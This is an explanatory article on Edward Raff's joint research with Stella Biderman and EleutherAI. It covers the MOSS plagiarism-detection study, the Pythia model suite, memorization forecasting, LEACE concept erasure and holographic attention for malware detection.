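# Edward Raff, Booz Allen Hamilton and EleutherAI: joint research on open language models

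## How Edward Raff came to publish with EleutherAI

Edward Raff is a computer scientist who led machine learning research at Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consulting firm that works for government agencies. Between 2022 and 2024 he published eight papers with Stella Biderman, a colleague at the firm. Biderman also led EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that trains language models and releases them for anyone to use. Four of the papers are about language models, including one that introduced Pythia, a set of 16 models that researchers can study at many stages of their training. None of the papers lists Raff as a member of EleutherAI, and Biderman is the visible link between the firm and the non-profit.

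### Raff and Booz Allen

Raff came to language models from computer security. He earned two degrees in computer science at Purdue University and, in 2018, a doctorate at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC). According to UMBC's *Professor Edward Raff*, his thesis was about detecting malware (harmful software) using data compression. Such methods use a compression program to measure how similar two files are, since files that compress well together have a lot in common.

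Raff ran the machine learning research team at Booz Allen. According to a staff profile that the firm still had online in March 2025, he trained technical staff across the firm and worked with "research-oriented clients" on problems that standard methods can't solve. The profile describes him as an expert on malware detection with a special interest in redesigning algorithms so that training scales to larger problems.

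ML Anthology, a bibliography of machine learning papers, lists 45 entries under *Raff, Edward* from 2017 to 2025. Many deal with malware, the analysis of compiled programs, attacks on machine learning systems, privacy, or whether other researchers can reproduce published results. Biderman is a coauthor on eight, one of which is a workshop version of another. The work with Biderman was therefore a modest share of what Raff published, and the work on language models was a smaller share.

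### EleutherAI and open models

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next token in a text, often a word or part of a word, and can therefore generate text one token at a time. Its size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. In 2020 the company OpenAI released GPT-3, then the most striking language model, as a service. Customers could send it text and get text back, but could not download the model.

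EleutherAI started in July 2020 as a group on Discord, a chat platform. Its founders, Connor Leahy, Leo Gao and Sid Black, wanted to build an open counterpart to GPT-3. They first called it LibreAI, but within the month they renamed it after the Greek word for liberty. At the end of 2020 they released the Pile, a large public collection of English text for training models. The group then released GPT-Neo in March 2021, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J that June, and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022.

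In early 2023 the group incorporated as a non-profit research institute, led by Biderman, Curtis Huebner and Shivanshu Purohit. Many other organisations were training and releasing large models by then, and EleutherAI shifted more of its effort to studying how models work.

"Open" can describe more than one kind of release. If a model has open weights, anyone can download its trained parameters, but the training data may or may not be available. A fully open model comes with the weights, the training data, the code and, ideally, checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at points during training. With only the weights, a researcher can probe the finished model but cannot check whether an odd answer was copied from the training text or see when in training a behavior appeared. Several of the joint papers address questions like these, which required fully open models.

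### Biderman's two jobs

Booz Allen's *Making AI Research Transparent and Accessible* (28 June 2023) is the fullest public account of how Biderman came to work for both organisations. It is publicity, and the firm had an obvious interest in looking like a generous employer.

Biderman studied mathematics and philosophy, applied for data science jobs and joined Booz Allen. Her first post there led her to a research group that gave government agencies outside expertise in mathematics, statistics and model building. Its members talked to analysts about their missions and looked at technology the agencies might deploy in two to five years. Biderman followed language research in her free time. Then GPT-3 was released and "quickly became a big fascination". She told her managers that this would be a high-impact area. They were evidently persuaded, because by 2023 most of her work at the firm concerned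 large language models and similar technology.

Biderman's work with EleutherAI began outside Booz Allen and then moved partly into it. Biderman told the company that very few employers would "support me in pursuing it during work hours", which is first-hand evidence that some EleutherAI work took place on the firm's time. The account does not give the number of hours, the terms or what Booz Allen received in return. It also describes EleutherAI as a volunteer group, although EleutherAI had incorporated some months earlier.

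Raff probably got involved mainly because he ran machine learning research at the firm where Biderman was doing machine learning research, though this is not stated in any document.

### Eight papers

Biderman and Raff wrote the first joint paper on language models, *Fooling MOSS Detection with Pretrained Language Models* (2022). They tested whether a student could use GPT-J to cheat on programming homework without alerting MOSS, a program that universities use to spot copied code. Raff's thesis also dealt with software that looks for telltale similarity and people who try to evade it.

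Three larger collaborations followed in 2023. *Pythia*, by Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, introduced the models. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, by Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, used them to examine whether one can predict which training passages a large model will reproduce word for word. *LEACE*, by Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, derived a formula for removing a concept such as gender from a model's internal representations.

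The remaining four papers are not about language models in this sense. One of them, *VQGAN-CLIP* (Crowson, Biderman and colleagues, 2022), shows how to make or edit an image from a written prompt by combining two existing models, without further training. VQGAN generates a candidate image, and CLIP, which can compare images with text, measures how far the image is from the prompt. The method then adjusts the numbers from which VQGAN builds the image to reduce that distance, and repeats the process 400 times.

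Human raters scored the results for twelve prompts on a scale from 1 to 5. VQGAN-CLIP averaged 4.6, and the next best model, a version of OpenAI's GLIDE, averaged 3.3. The selection of images favored the other models, because Crowson and colleagues picked the best of five for each of them but used VQGAN-CLIP's first attempt. The comparison did not include the strongest models, however. It used a smaller released version of GLIDE and an independent imitation of DALL-E because OpenAI's researchers had refused access to the full models, which illustrates why a group like EleutherAI existed.

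The last three papers belong to a line of research that Raff had started without Biderman. They use holographic reduced representations, a way of storing several associations in a single vector (a list of numbers). ML Anthology lists two papers on the method by Raff and others, from 2021 and 2022, before the first with Biderman as a coauthor. Mohammad Mahmudul Alam of UMBC is first author on all three joint papers.

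The motive was again malware. A program file is a sequence of bytes, much as a text is a sequence of tokens, but it can be enormously longer. This is a problem for the transformer, the design behind modern language models. In a step called self-attention, a standard transformer compares every element of a sequence with every other. For a sequence of T elements, each a vector of H numbers, the computation required grows in proportion to T²H, which becomes impractical at 100,000 bytes.

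*Recasting Self-Attention with Holographic Reduced Representations* (Alam, Raff and colleagues, 2023) uses an operation called binding to avoid the pairwise comparison. For example, binding the vector for "red" to the vector for "cat", binding "yellow" to "dog", and adding the two results produces a single vector of the original length. Unbinding that vector with "red" gives a noisy approximation of "cat".

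In a transformer, each element of the sequence supplies a query, a key and a value. The new method works as follows:

1. It binds every key to its value and adds up all the results, so that one vector stands for the whole sequence.
2. It unbinds that vector with each query, which yields a noisy estimate of the matching value.
3. It compares the estimate with the true value and turns the similarity scores into weights. This last step cancels most of the noise, because the noise is of similar size in every score.

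The computation now grows in proportion to TH log H, so doubling the length of the file only doubles the work. The result is not mathematically equivalent to ordinary self-attention, and the theory assumes random vectors, which a trained network doesn't have, so the case for the method is experimental. On EMBER, a malware benchmark with 600,000 labelled training files, Alam and colleagues ran the method on sequences of up to 131,072 bytes and got the best accuracy of the transformers they compared, most of which ran out of memory or time at shorter lengths. On a standard set of long-sequence tests, it came close to the best accuracy and trained up to 280 times faster, a figure that multiplies a 28-fold gain in speed by a tenfold cut in the number of passes over the data.

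Two follow-up papers appeared in 2024. *Holographic Global Convolutional Networks for Long-Range Prediction Tasks in Malware Detection* (Alam, Raff and colleagues, 2024) presents a different kind of network built from the same components and reports record results on three malware benchmarks. *A Walsh Hadamard Derived Linear Vector Symbolic Architecture* (Alam, Oberle and colleagues, 2024) introduces a new binding operation that requires less computation and also works well inside a trained network.

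The table lists the affiliations Raff and Biderman gave on each paper, in the preprint or the conference version. All the venues are academic conferences.

| Paper | Venue | Raff | Biderman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biderman and Raff, MOSS study | CIKM 2022 | Booz Allen | Booz Allen, EleutherAI |
| Crowson and colleagues, VQGAN-CLIP | ECCV 2022 | Booz Allen | EleutherAI, Booz Allen |
| Biderman and colleagues, Pythia | ICML 2023 | Booz Allen | EleutherAI, Booz Allen |
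| Alam and colleagues, self-attention | ICML 2023 | UMBC, Laboratory for Physical Sciences, Booz Allen | Laboratory for Physical Sciences, Booz Allen, EleutherAI |
| Biderman and colleagues, memorization | NeurIPS 2023 | Booz Allen, UMBC | Booz Allen, EleutherAI |
| Belrose and colleagues, LEACE | NeurIPS 2023 | Booz Allen | EleutherAI, Booz Allen |
| Alam and colleagues, malware networks | AISTATS 2024 | UMBC, Booz Allen | Booz Allen |
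| Alam and colleagues, binding operation | NeurIPS 2024 | UMBC, Booz Allen | Booz Allen |

Raff was a Booz Allen researcher, also affiliated with UMBC, who wrote papers with people from EleutherAI. Biderman lists EleutherAI as an affiliation on six papers, but Raff lists it on none, so these papers are not grounds for calling him an EleutherAI researcher.

Beyond that, the bylines are weak evidence. Biderman listed EleutherAI on the 2023 self-attention paper but not on the two 2024 papers in the same line of work, so it is hard to infer a paper's purpose from an affiliation. Biderman's contact address also varies, with a Booz Allen address on the MOSS and memorization papers and an EleutherAI address on Pythia and LEACE.

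The author lists don't show who did which part of the work. Raff is tenth of thirteen authors on Pythia, but the names after the first two are almost alphabetical, so his position doesn't indicate how much he contributed. He is last of seven on the memorization paper, which in many fields is the senior researcher's place, but machine learning has no firm rule about this. The two organisations are known to have shared an employee, which could by itself explain their joint bylines. They may also have had a formal agreement, but the papers' affiliations are not evidence of one.

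### The 2025 book and later posts

Raff and Biderman's most recent joint publication is a book, *How Large Language Models Work* (Raff, Farris and Biderman, 2025), which explains the technology in about 200 pages and assumes no knowledge of machine learning. Their co-author, Drew Farris, was Booz Allen's director of AI research. The cover says the three wrote it "for Booz Allen Hamilton", and in the acknowledgements they thank colleagues at the firm for supporting the work. The book was a company project in a way that the papers with EleutherAI, at least on their face, were not.

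Two of the nine chapters in the Manning book come closest to a public statement of the joint views of Raff and his two co-authors. One of them, *Misconceptions, limits, and eminent abilities of LLMs*, calls it hyperbole to believe that language models learn continually, are more intelligent than people and will soon solve every problem on earth. It accepts that some concerns are legitimate but describes many worries as "blown out of proportion".

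Their main argument concerns self-improvement. In the captions to Manning's *Misconceptions, Limits, and Eminent Abilities of LLMs*, they write that almost every technology follows an S-curve, in which progress is fast for a while and then slows as constraints on power, data and computing capacity take hold. Anyone who expects models to improve themselves without end must believe that such constraints can always be overcome. This is a reasonable argument against *infinite* improvement, but it doesn't establish how high the curve goes before it flattens, and a model could do a good deal to improve its successors well before that point. In the chapter's summary they go further than the argument supports, stating flatly that language models cannot improve themselves. That was also a judgement on the models of mid-2025.

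The closing chapter, Manning's *Ethics of building and using LLMs*, discusses whether to automate all human work, whether language models pose an existential risk, and what developers owe the people whose writing they train on. The authors say these are common concerns that readers should know about, because people unaware of them "will have no voice in their resolution".

The question about training data concerned Biderman's own work at EleutherAI. The group's dataset, the Pile, contained copyrighted books and video subtitles. In June 2025, the month the book came out, EleutherAI released a successor, the Common Pile, which contains only works whose licences permit their use as training data.

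Raff seems to have left Booz Allen that same year. The Org's *Edward Raff*, a profile in a third-party staff directory, lists him as a senior director at the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike since 2025. The move would make sense for a malware specialist, but a directory entry is weaker evidence than a company statement, and UMBC's undated profile lists him at Booz Allen. EleutherAI's *Staff* listed Biderman as executive director in December 2026, but it is less clear whether she was still at Booz Allen then, since the latest document to place her there is the book.

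## Experiments on open models: plagiarism detection, training order and memorization

The main experiments of 2022 and 2023 used models that are small and outdated by today's standards. Because all the experiments relied on public training data, other researchers have been able to check the results. Later work has overturned one of the main findings, that a text's place in the training order has little effect on whether a model memorizes it.

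### GPT-J and the MOSS study

MOSS (Measure of Software Similarity) had more than 300,000 active accounts in 2020. It scores how similar two programs are, which assumes that a cheating student starts from someone else's solution. A language model can write a new solution, which may leave MOSS with nothing to match. Biderman and Raff tested whether GPT-J was good enough to write such solutions. At the time, they considered it the most powerful model that the public could easily use for free.

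Biderman and Raff took seven introductory Java exercises from an existing research dataset. The easiest is to print "Welcome to Java" five times, and the last is to sum the diagonal of a 4 × 4 matrix. For each exercise, the dataset has an original solution, 15 solutions that teaching assistants wrote independently, and about 50 copies of the original, disguised at six levels of sophistication. The researchers could therefore compare GPT-J's scores with those of known copies and known independent work.

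GPT-J produced 15 completions for each of the seven exercises, 105 in all. Biderman and Raff judged 31 of them correct, allowing light repairs that a beginner could make. Another 5 solved part of the problem, 9 were wrong, 4 were written in C, and 56 were not code. Biderman and Raff also write that GPT-J solved six of the exercises with no editing, but their count of errors lists error-free solutions for only five, and GPT-J reached six only with repairs allowed.

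MOSS did not single out any of the 31 correct programs. In the table, the original solution would score 1. Exercise 4, a table of miles and kilometers, is missing because GPT-J never solved it.

| Exercise | Barely disguised copies | Best disguised copies | Independent solutions | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.357 | 0.512 | 0.691 |
| 2 | 0.995 | 0.652 | 0.811 | 0.492 |
| 3 | 0.996 | 0.653 | 0.872 | 0.573 |
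| 5 | 0.964 | 0.459 | 0.440 | 0.440 |
| 6 | 0.930 | 0.462 | 0.644 | 0.266 |
| 7 | 0.977 | 0.726 | 0.798 | 0.669 |

On four exercises GPT-J's code was less similar to the original than the teaching assistants' code was, and on exercise 5 the two tied. On exercise 1 GPT-J's code was more similar, scoring 0.691 against 0.512 for independent work, but the three crudest kinds of copy all scored at least 0.926. That exercise is to print a line five times, and there are few ways to write such a program.

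The scores also raise a doubt about the test itself. On exercise 3, independent solutions scored 0.872, while copies at the second and third levels of disguise scored 0.874. If MOSS can hardly tell independent work from a lightly disguised copy, evading it is not much of an achievement. Programs this short leave little room for variety, so the study is weak evidence about longer assignments. Biderman and Raff mention that they used a small number of completions and didn't experiment with the wording of the prompts.

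Another possible explanation for the correct answers was that the exercises were in GPT-J's training data and the model was reproducing memorized solutions. Biderman and Raff could check this because GPT-J was trained on the Pile. They searched all 800 gigabytes for exact matches of 20 or more tokens with the exercises or GPT-J's answers, and found none. This rules out long verbatim copying, but not a memorized solution with the variables renamed. It also means that teachers could not have solved the plagiarism problem by writing new questions.

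A teacher might instead collect samples of GPT-J's code and look for shared features. MOSS did not rate the samples as notably similar to each other, and a clustering algorithm failed to separate them from human work. But when Biderman and Raff mapped all the similarity scores, much of GPT-J's code fell in a separate area, which it seems a better detector could use. They argued that a detector tuned on the human solutions would probably fail elsewhere, because those solutions all came from one course. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

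Because the paper describes a free way to cheat, they justified publishing it by arguing that teachers needed to know about the weakness and that in-person exams would still expose students who couldn't program. They also had no evidence that GPT-J could get students through more advanced courses. They suggested using the model openly in class, for example by having students rank its solutions and describe the errors.

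The point about advanced courses no longer holds, since current models can handle much harder programming. The success rate of 31 in 105 is also out of date. Better models make the underlying problem worse, because MOSS detects shared code and a newly written program may not contain any.

### Pythia: one data order for every model

GPT-J was a single finished model. To study how a behavior develops during training or changes with model size, researchers need a family of models that differ in as little else as possible. Biderman and colleagues built such a family, *Pythia*, in eight sizes, with 70M, 160M, 410M, 1B, 1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B parameters. They trained each size once on the Pile and once on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicate documents, for a total of 16 models.

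Each training step used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, for a total of 299,892,736,000 tokens over 143,000 steps. The full Pile contains 334 billion tokens by the same count, so the standard models were trained on roughly nine tenths of it. The deduplicated copy has 207 billion, so the models trained on it made about one and a half passes through the data. Each model has 154 checkpoints: one from before training, ten from steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one from every thousandth step.

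Within each dataset, all eight models were trained on the same text in the same order. Suppose at step 80,000 the 12B model can answer a question and the 1B model can't. Both have trained on the same text, so the difference must come from size or from the few settings that vary with size, such as the learning rate. Researchers can also go back to a checkpoint, change the text that came next and rerun the rest of the training. The design's main weakness is that each model was trained only once, so it can't show how much the results vary by chance. Biderman and colleagues estimated that 25 runs of each would have cost about $10 million.

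They trained the whole suite twice because the first version had inconsistent batch sizes and learning-rate schedules. In March 2023 they replaced it with a more uniform version and reran all their analyses, and the findings held.

One of these analyses dealt with gender bias. For four of the deduplicated models, the team reran the last 7% of training on the same text, but with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. For the 1.4B model, they also did this with the last 21%. On a benchmark that tests which pronoun a model picks for a person in a given occupation, the models chose the stereotyped pronoun less often at every size, and the 6.9B model began to favor the unstereotyped one. General language ability barely declined. Scores on another bias benchmark also fell, but they were noisy, and the team couldn't tell whether the noise came from the models or the benchmark.

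This is good causal evidence because only the pronouns changed. It doesn't show developers how to get a neutral model, as the overshoot at 6.9B illustrates. Few people seem to have taken it further. In *Position*, which calls for more research on how models develop during training, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) remark that the literature on gender bias has yet to build on it.

The team also examined whether models do better on things that come up often in their training data. They tested the models on arithmetic and trivia questions at several checkpoints and counted how often the relevant numbers or names had appeared by then. They report that in models with at least 2.8B parameters, accuracy began to correlate with frequency after step 65,000, about 45% of the way through training. Smaller models mostly did not show this effect.

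The change seems more gradual in their multiplication figures. With four worked examples in the prompt, the gap in the 12B model's accuracy between the most common and rarest tenths of numbers grew from 13 percentage points at step 13,000 to 29 at step 39,000, 47 at step 65,000 and 76 at the end of training. The evidence is also only a correlation, since common numbers may be easier to multiply for other reasons.

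### Does it matter when a model sees a text?

The remaining Pythia analysis concerned memorization, defined in these studies as exact reproduction. The team gave the model the first 32 tokens of a training sequence and checked whether it produced the next 32 exactly. Several team members expected models to memorize text more if it came late in training, because the models would have less time to absorb it. If so, developers could protect sensitive text by moving it earlier.

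If order makes no difference, memorized sequences should turn up at a constant average rate throughout the data. The number k in each batch should then follow a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for independent events that occur at a steady rate:

P(k) = λᵏe^(−λ) / k!

where λ is the average number per batch. The counts for the 12B model fitted this curve extremely well. Biderman and colleagues concluded that order has little impact and that developers can't reduce memorization by putting sensitive text at the beginning or the end.

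This finding did not hold up. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the probability a model assigns to each of up to a million training passages and compared it with the passage's position in training. Pythia models, and those of another fully open family called OLMo, gave slightly higher probabilities to later passages. The correlation was typically only between 0.001 and 0.1, but over so many passages it could not be chance. The aim was to give developers who know the order of their own training data a way to show that somebody else's model derives from theirs.

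The same test revealed a labelling error in Pythia. EleutherAI had released the 2.8B model as deduplicated, but the test gave evidence (p = 10⁻⁶⁰) that it was trained on the ordinary Pile. Anyone who used it to study the effect of removing duplicates was probably comparing two models with the same training data.

The Poisson test could easily have missed an effect this small. It used only the distribution of the counts, not the order of the batches, and a slight upward drift in the rate would hardly change that distribution. It also counted only exact reproductions, but a shift in probability shows up long before a model can reproduce a passage exactly.

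The effect is much larger when the text is repeated and the repetition then stops. For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) built a set of open models for studying memorization and inserted book passages, invented biographies and test questions into the training data up to 256 times each. In some 1B-parameter models, they confined the insertions to one part of training. The finished model had not memorized the material when the insertions stopped after the first quarter of training. A model trained with all the insertions in the last quarter memorized more than one trained with them spread throughout.

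Wei and colleagues therefore advise developers to put sensitive data early. *Pythia* gave the same advice in 2023, but only because a developer could then notice a problem before the run was over. In 2026, Biderman and colleagues accepted that later work had confirmed the original hypothesis, and they treat the episode as an example of how science should proceed.

### Predicting what a model will memorize

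In their 2023 memorization study, Biderman and colleagues asked whether an engineer could cheaply predict, before paying for a large model's full training run, if the model would memorize specific passages in its training data that it must not memorize.

They used the same 32-token test and defined a score for partial matches:

score = (1/N) × Σ 1(Sₘ₊ᵢ = Gₘ₊ᵢ), summed over i = 1 to N

Here S is the training text, G is the model's output, and M and N are the lengths of the prompt and the continuation, both 32. The term 1(…) is 1 if the two tokens in a position match and 0 if they don't, so the score is the share of positions that match. In one of the paper's examples, the true continuation is "Billy Bob. They are on trial for tax fraud", which counts as ten tokens. A model that writes "Billy Bob. Are they really on trial for tax" scores 0.3, because only the first three tokens match and the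 other words the two texts share are in different positions. A sequence counts as memorized only if its score is 1.

The engineer can forecast memorization by training a smaller model on the same data, or by stopping the large model's training partway and testing it. The table shows how well each method predicted what the finished 12B model had memorized. Its compute estimates use the study's rule of thumb that compute is proportional to parameters times tokens.

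| Predictor | Approximate cost, as share of the full 12B run | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M model | 0.6% | 0.956 | 0.197 |
| 410M model | 3% | 0.940 | 0.401 |
| 1.4B model | 12% | 0.926 | 0.554 |
| 6.9B model | 58% | 0.884 | 0.795 |
| 12B model, partly trained | 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| 12B model, partly trained | 58% | 0.911 | 0.711 |
| 12B model, partly trained | 86% | 0.943 | 0.916 |

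Precision is high for all the smaller models. When the 70M model has memorized a sequence, the 12B model has nearly always memorized it too. But of every 1,000 sequences that the 12B model memorized, the 70M model memorized only about 197, compared with 554 for the 1.4B model and 795 for the 6.9B model.

The engineer needs high recall because a miss is much worse than a false alarm. A false alarm wastes a cheap test model, while a miss means paying for the full model and then finding that it leaks private data. A passage that the small model fails to reproduce is still probably safe, because models never memorize most of their training text. But the method misses 803 of every 1,000 passages that the full model does memorize, so it is useless to an engineer who has to catch nearly all of them.

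Stopping the large model early predicts memorization no better than training a smaller model. Recall reaches 0.916 only after 86% of the large model's training budget. At 58% of that budget, the fully trained 6.9B model is the better predictor. Biderman and colleagues concluded that neither method gives a reliable forecast unless the engineer spends a sizable fraction of the full budget.

Because of an error in the analysis code, an earlier draft reported substantially higher recall for the partly trained models, which made early testing look like a workable safeguard. The team corrected the figures, rewrote the conclusions and described the error in a separate section. They had shared drafts with EleutherAI's reading group and on its public Discord server, and they thank three readers, one of them under the pseudonym Gurkenglas, for identifying errors and questioning assumptions. They don't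 say whether any of the three found this error.

About 92% of the sequences that the 12B model could recite at the earliest checkpoint, a sixth of the way through training, were still memorized at the end. The Hubble models, by contrast, forgot what they had seen early. The likely reason is that duplicates in the Pile keep recurring, whereas Wei and colleagues stopped the repetition. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) reports a mechanism that fits this explanation. In Pythia, training on other text keeps eroding the memory of heavily repeated sequences, so the model needs to see them again to retain them. Such training erodes the memory of rare sequences much less.

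Attempts to improve on the 2023 forecasts have partly succeeded. In *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2024) trained a separate network to predict which tokens a Pythia model would reproduce. The network did better on text that the model had not memorized, so the memorized passages, which the engineer has to catch, were again harder to predict. In June 2026 Biderman and colleagues still listed the original question as open.

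Three months later, Eichin and colleagues got the most promising result by combining the model's prediction error on a passage with measures of how training updates affect that passage. At step 10,000, 7% of the way through training, they could predict with 90.6% accuracy whether the finished 1B model would memorize a sequence, compared with 84.4% using prediction error alone. For the 6.9B model, the figures were 88.3% and 77.3%.

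This is much earlier than anything in the 2023 study, but the test was much easier. It covered 128 sequences, half of them memorized. Memorized text is rare in real training data, so an error rate of 9% would probably produce more false alarms than correct detections. Computing the measures for a whole training set is also infeasible, and Eichin and colleagues call the method a proof of concept.

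Between 10% and 20% of the sequences they drew from the published 2023 list of memorized text failed the 32-token test when they repeated it. They attributed this to small numerical differences in hardware and software. Usually only a few tokens were wrong, but under the 32-token rule a sequence with even one wrong token doesn't count as memorized.

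## LEACE: a method for removing a concept from a model's representations

A language model encodes text as lists of numbers called representations. A simple classifier can often use these numbers to identify the gender of the person described, or whether a word is a noun or a verb. A company that screens job applications may want to remove information about gender so that it doesn't affect the result. A researcher can test whether a model relies on a property by removing it and measuring how much worse the model performs.

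LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) uses a formula to remove a concept from a model's representations. Belrose and colleagues, with Raff and Biderman as the last two authors, proved that it removes everything a linear classifier could use to detect the concept while changing the representations as little as possible. The proof covers only linear classifiers, and later work has found that a lot of information about the concept can remain.

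### Linear guardedness

A linear classifier multiplies each number in a representation by a weight, then adds the results and a constant to get a score. Earlier erasure methods mostly relied on repeated training. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), for example, trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, deletes the direction the classifier uses, and starts again. This can take dozens of rounds and damages unrelated information.

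Belrose and colleagues started by defining representations as *linearly guarding* a concept if no linear classifier can predict the concept from them with a lower average loss than the best constant guess. The loss is the penalty for a bad prediction, and a constant guess is the same for every text. The definition covers all convex losses, which include the usual training losses. A loss is convex if the loss of an average prediction is never higher than the average loss of the individual predictions.

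The paper's central result is that representations linearly guard a concept exactly when every class has the same mean representation. To guard gender, for example, the average representation of texts about women must equal the average for texts about men.

Suppose the class means are equal. A linear classifier's average prediction for a class is its prediction at the class mean, so its average prediction is the same for every class. Because the loss is convex, the classifier's average loss on each class is at least the loss of that shared prediction. The classifier therefore can do no better than a constant guess.

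If the class means differ, a linear classifier can do better than the best constant guess. Adding a small weight to that guess, in the direction in which one class's mean differs from the others, lowers the cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers.

The classes have equal mean representations exactly when the covariance between the representation and the class labels is zero. An eraser therefore only has to remove that covariance, which doesn't require training classifiers.

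### The formula

LEACE edits a representation x as follows:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X])

- X stands for the model's representations in general, and E[X] is their mean.
- W is the whitening matrix, the pseudoinverse of the square root of X's covariance matrix. (A pseudoinverse is a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix.) W rescales the data so that the variance is 1 in every direction in which the data vary.
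- P is the orthogonal projection onto the whitened directions that correlate with the concept. Formally, these are the column space of WΣ, where Σ is the matrix of covariances between X and the class labels.
- W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, which reverses the whitening.

Suppose a representation has only two numbers and there are two equally likely classes, with means (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The overall mean is then (0, 0). Let the overall covariance matrix be [[2, 1], [1, 2]], so each number has variance 2 and their covariance is 1. For the point (3, 2), the steps are:

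1. Whitening turns (3, 2) into about (1.94, 0.94).
2. Projection keeps the part along the whitened difference between the class means, about (1.58, −0.42).
3. Unwhitening turns that part into (2, 0).
4. Subtracting it from the original point leaves (1, 2).

LEACE maps each point (x₁, x₂) to (x₂/2, x₂). This moves both class means to (0, 0), so no linear classifier can beat a constant guess.

A more obvious solution is an orthogonal projection that sets the first number to zero, turning (3, 2) into (0, 2). This guards the concept just as well, but the mean squared change is 2, compared with 1.5 for LEACE. LEACE changes the representations less because the two numbers are correlated. The second has no covariance with the class, and half of it is the best linear estimate of the first, so LEACE can restore part of the first number without restoring the class difference.

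Belrose and colleagues proved that LEACE makes the smallest mean squared change of any guarding edit that multiplies a representation by a matrix and adds a constant. Fitting the formula requires examples labelled with the concept, but applying it to new text requires no labels.

### Gender in biographies

The researchers tested LEACE on BERT, an older Google model that fills in missing words, using short biographies labelled by gender and profession. After erasure, a linear classifier could predict gender no better than chance. LEACE was about 100 times faster than RLACE, an earlier method that came close to the same result through lengthy optimization.

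Accuracy at predicting a person's profession fell only slightly after the erasure, from 79.3% to 77.3%. The measure of bias was the gap between women and men in true-positive rates, such as the share of real nurses whom the classifier labels as nurses. The typical gap across professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But refitting the profession classifier on the erased representations raised accuracy to 78.1% and the gap to 0.158, which undid most of the improvement in fairness.

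This is probably because LEACE equalizes the averages for men and women across the whole dataset, while the gap is the difference between men and women within one profession. Anyone using LEACE for fairness should therefore measure the final classifier's bias rather than rely on the theorem.

### Concept scrubbing

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and a concept deleted at one layer may still be readable at the next. INLP does too much damage to be used at every layer. In a test on single layers of BERT, it removed 360 dimensions trying to erase part of speech and still left some of the information readable, while LEACE removed 17.

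Belrose and colleagues used LEACE for what they call concept scrubbing. They fitted the formula to the first layer's input, erased the concept there, and ran that layer on the edited representations. They then repeated the process with a new formula for each layer through the last. Fitting all the formulas in advance could fail because each edit changes the input to later layers.

They scrubbed part-of-speech information from four Pythia models and three sizes of LLaMA, Meta's language model. As a control, they erased the same number of random directions as LEACE removes. The table gives the loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The last column gives the loss for predictions based only on how common each token is.

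| Model | Untouched | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Token frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
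| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

SAL (spectral attribute removal) is an older method that uses an orthogonal projection, like the one that gave (0, 2) in the example. Like LEACE, it guards the concept perfectly, so its higher loss presumably comes from removing other information as well. Belrose and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on part of speech, and that a test with SAL alone would have exaggerated this reliance.

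The LEACE figures may exaggerate it too. Three of the four scrubbed Pythia models did worse than predictions from token frequency alone. A model that had lost only information about nouns and verbs should still benefit from context, so scrubbing probably damaged other things as well. The control is also rather weak, since removing random directions probably harms a model less than removing directions that carry any information.

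At some layers, LEACE made the representations grow until the model produced invalid numbers. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by mixing in SAL's projection wherever the total variance would otherwise have increased. The mixture still removes the concept, but the edit is no longer the smallest possible.

### What the proof does not cover

Suppose every member of class A has the representation 0, while half of class B has −1 and half has +1. Both classes have a mean of 0, so the representations linearly guard the class. A classifier that squares the number can still identify the class of every member. If the classes are equally common, even a cut-off at 0.5 would get 75% right, which is possible because linear guardedness is defined for convex losses and accuracy is not one.

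Nonlinear classifiers can also recover erased concepts from real representations. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), He, Li and colleagues applied LEACE to image models' representations of celebrity faces, then tried to recover attributes such as smiling. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. On new images, linear classifiers averaged 0.538 to 0.554 across the four models, but small neural networks averaged 0.863 to 0.903. The linear classifiers scored slightly above chance because LEACE's guarantee is exact only for the data used to fit the eraser.

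Language models are nonlinear, so in principle they could use information about the concept that LEACE leaves behind. Belrose and colleagues argued that linear erasure might be enough in practice, because networks seem to encode many features linearly. They also conjectured that it is generally infeasible to block every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, since a representation could hold a concept in effectively encrypted form.

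Later papers have tried to erase nonlinear information anyway. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, a 2025 follow-up to LEACE, reports that all of its quadratic erasers backfired, while LEACE reliably made features harder to learn. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti had more success with an eraser that reduces nonlinear dependence in small steps (*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, 2026).

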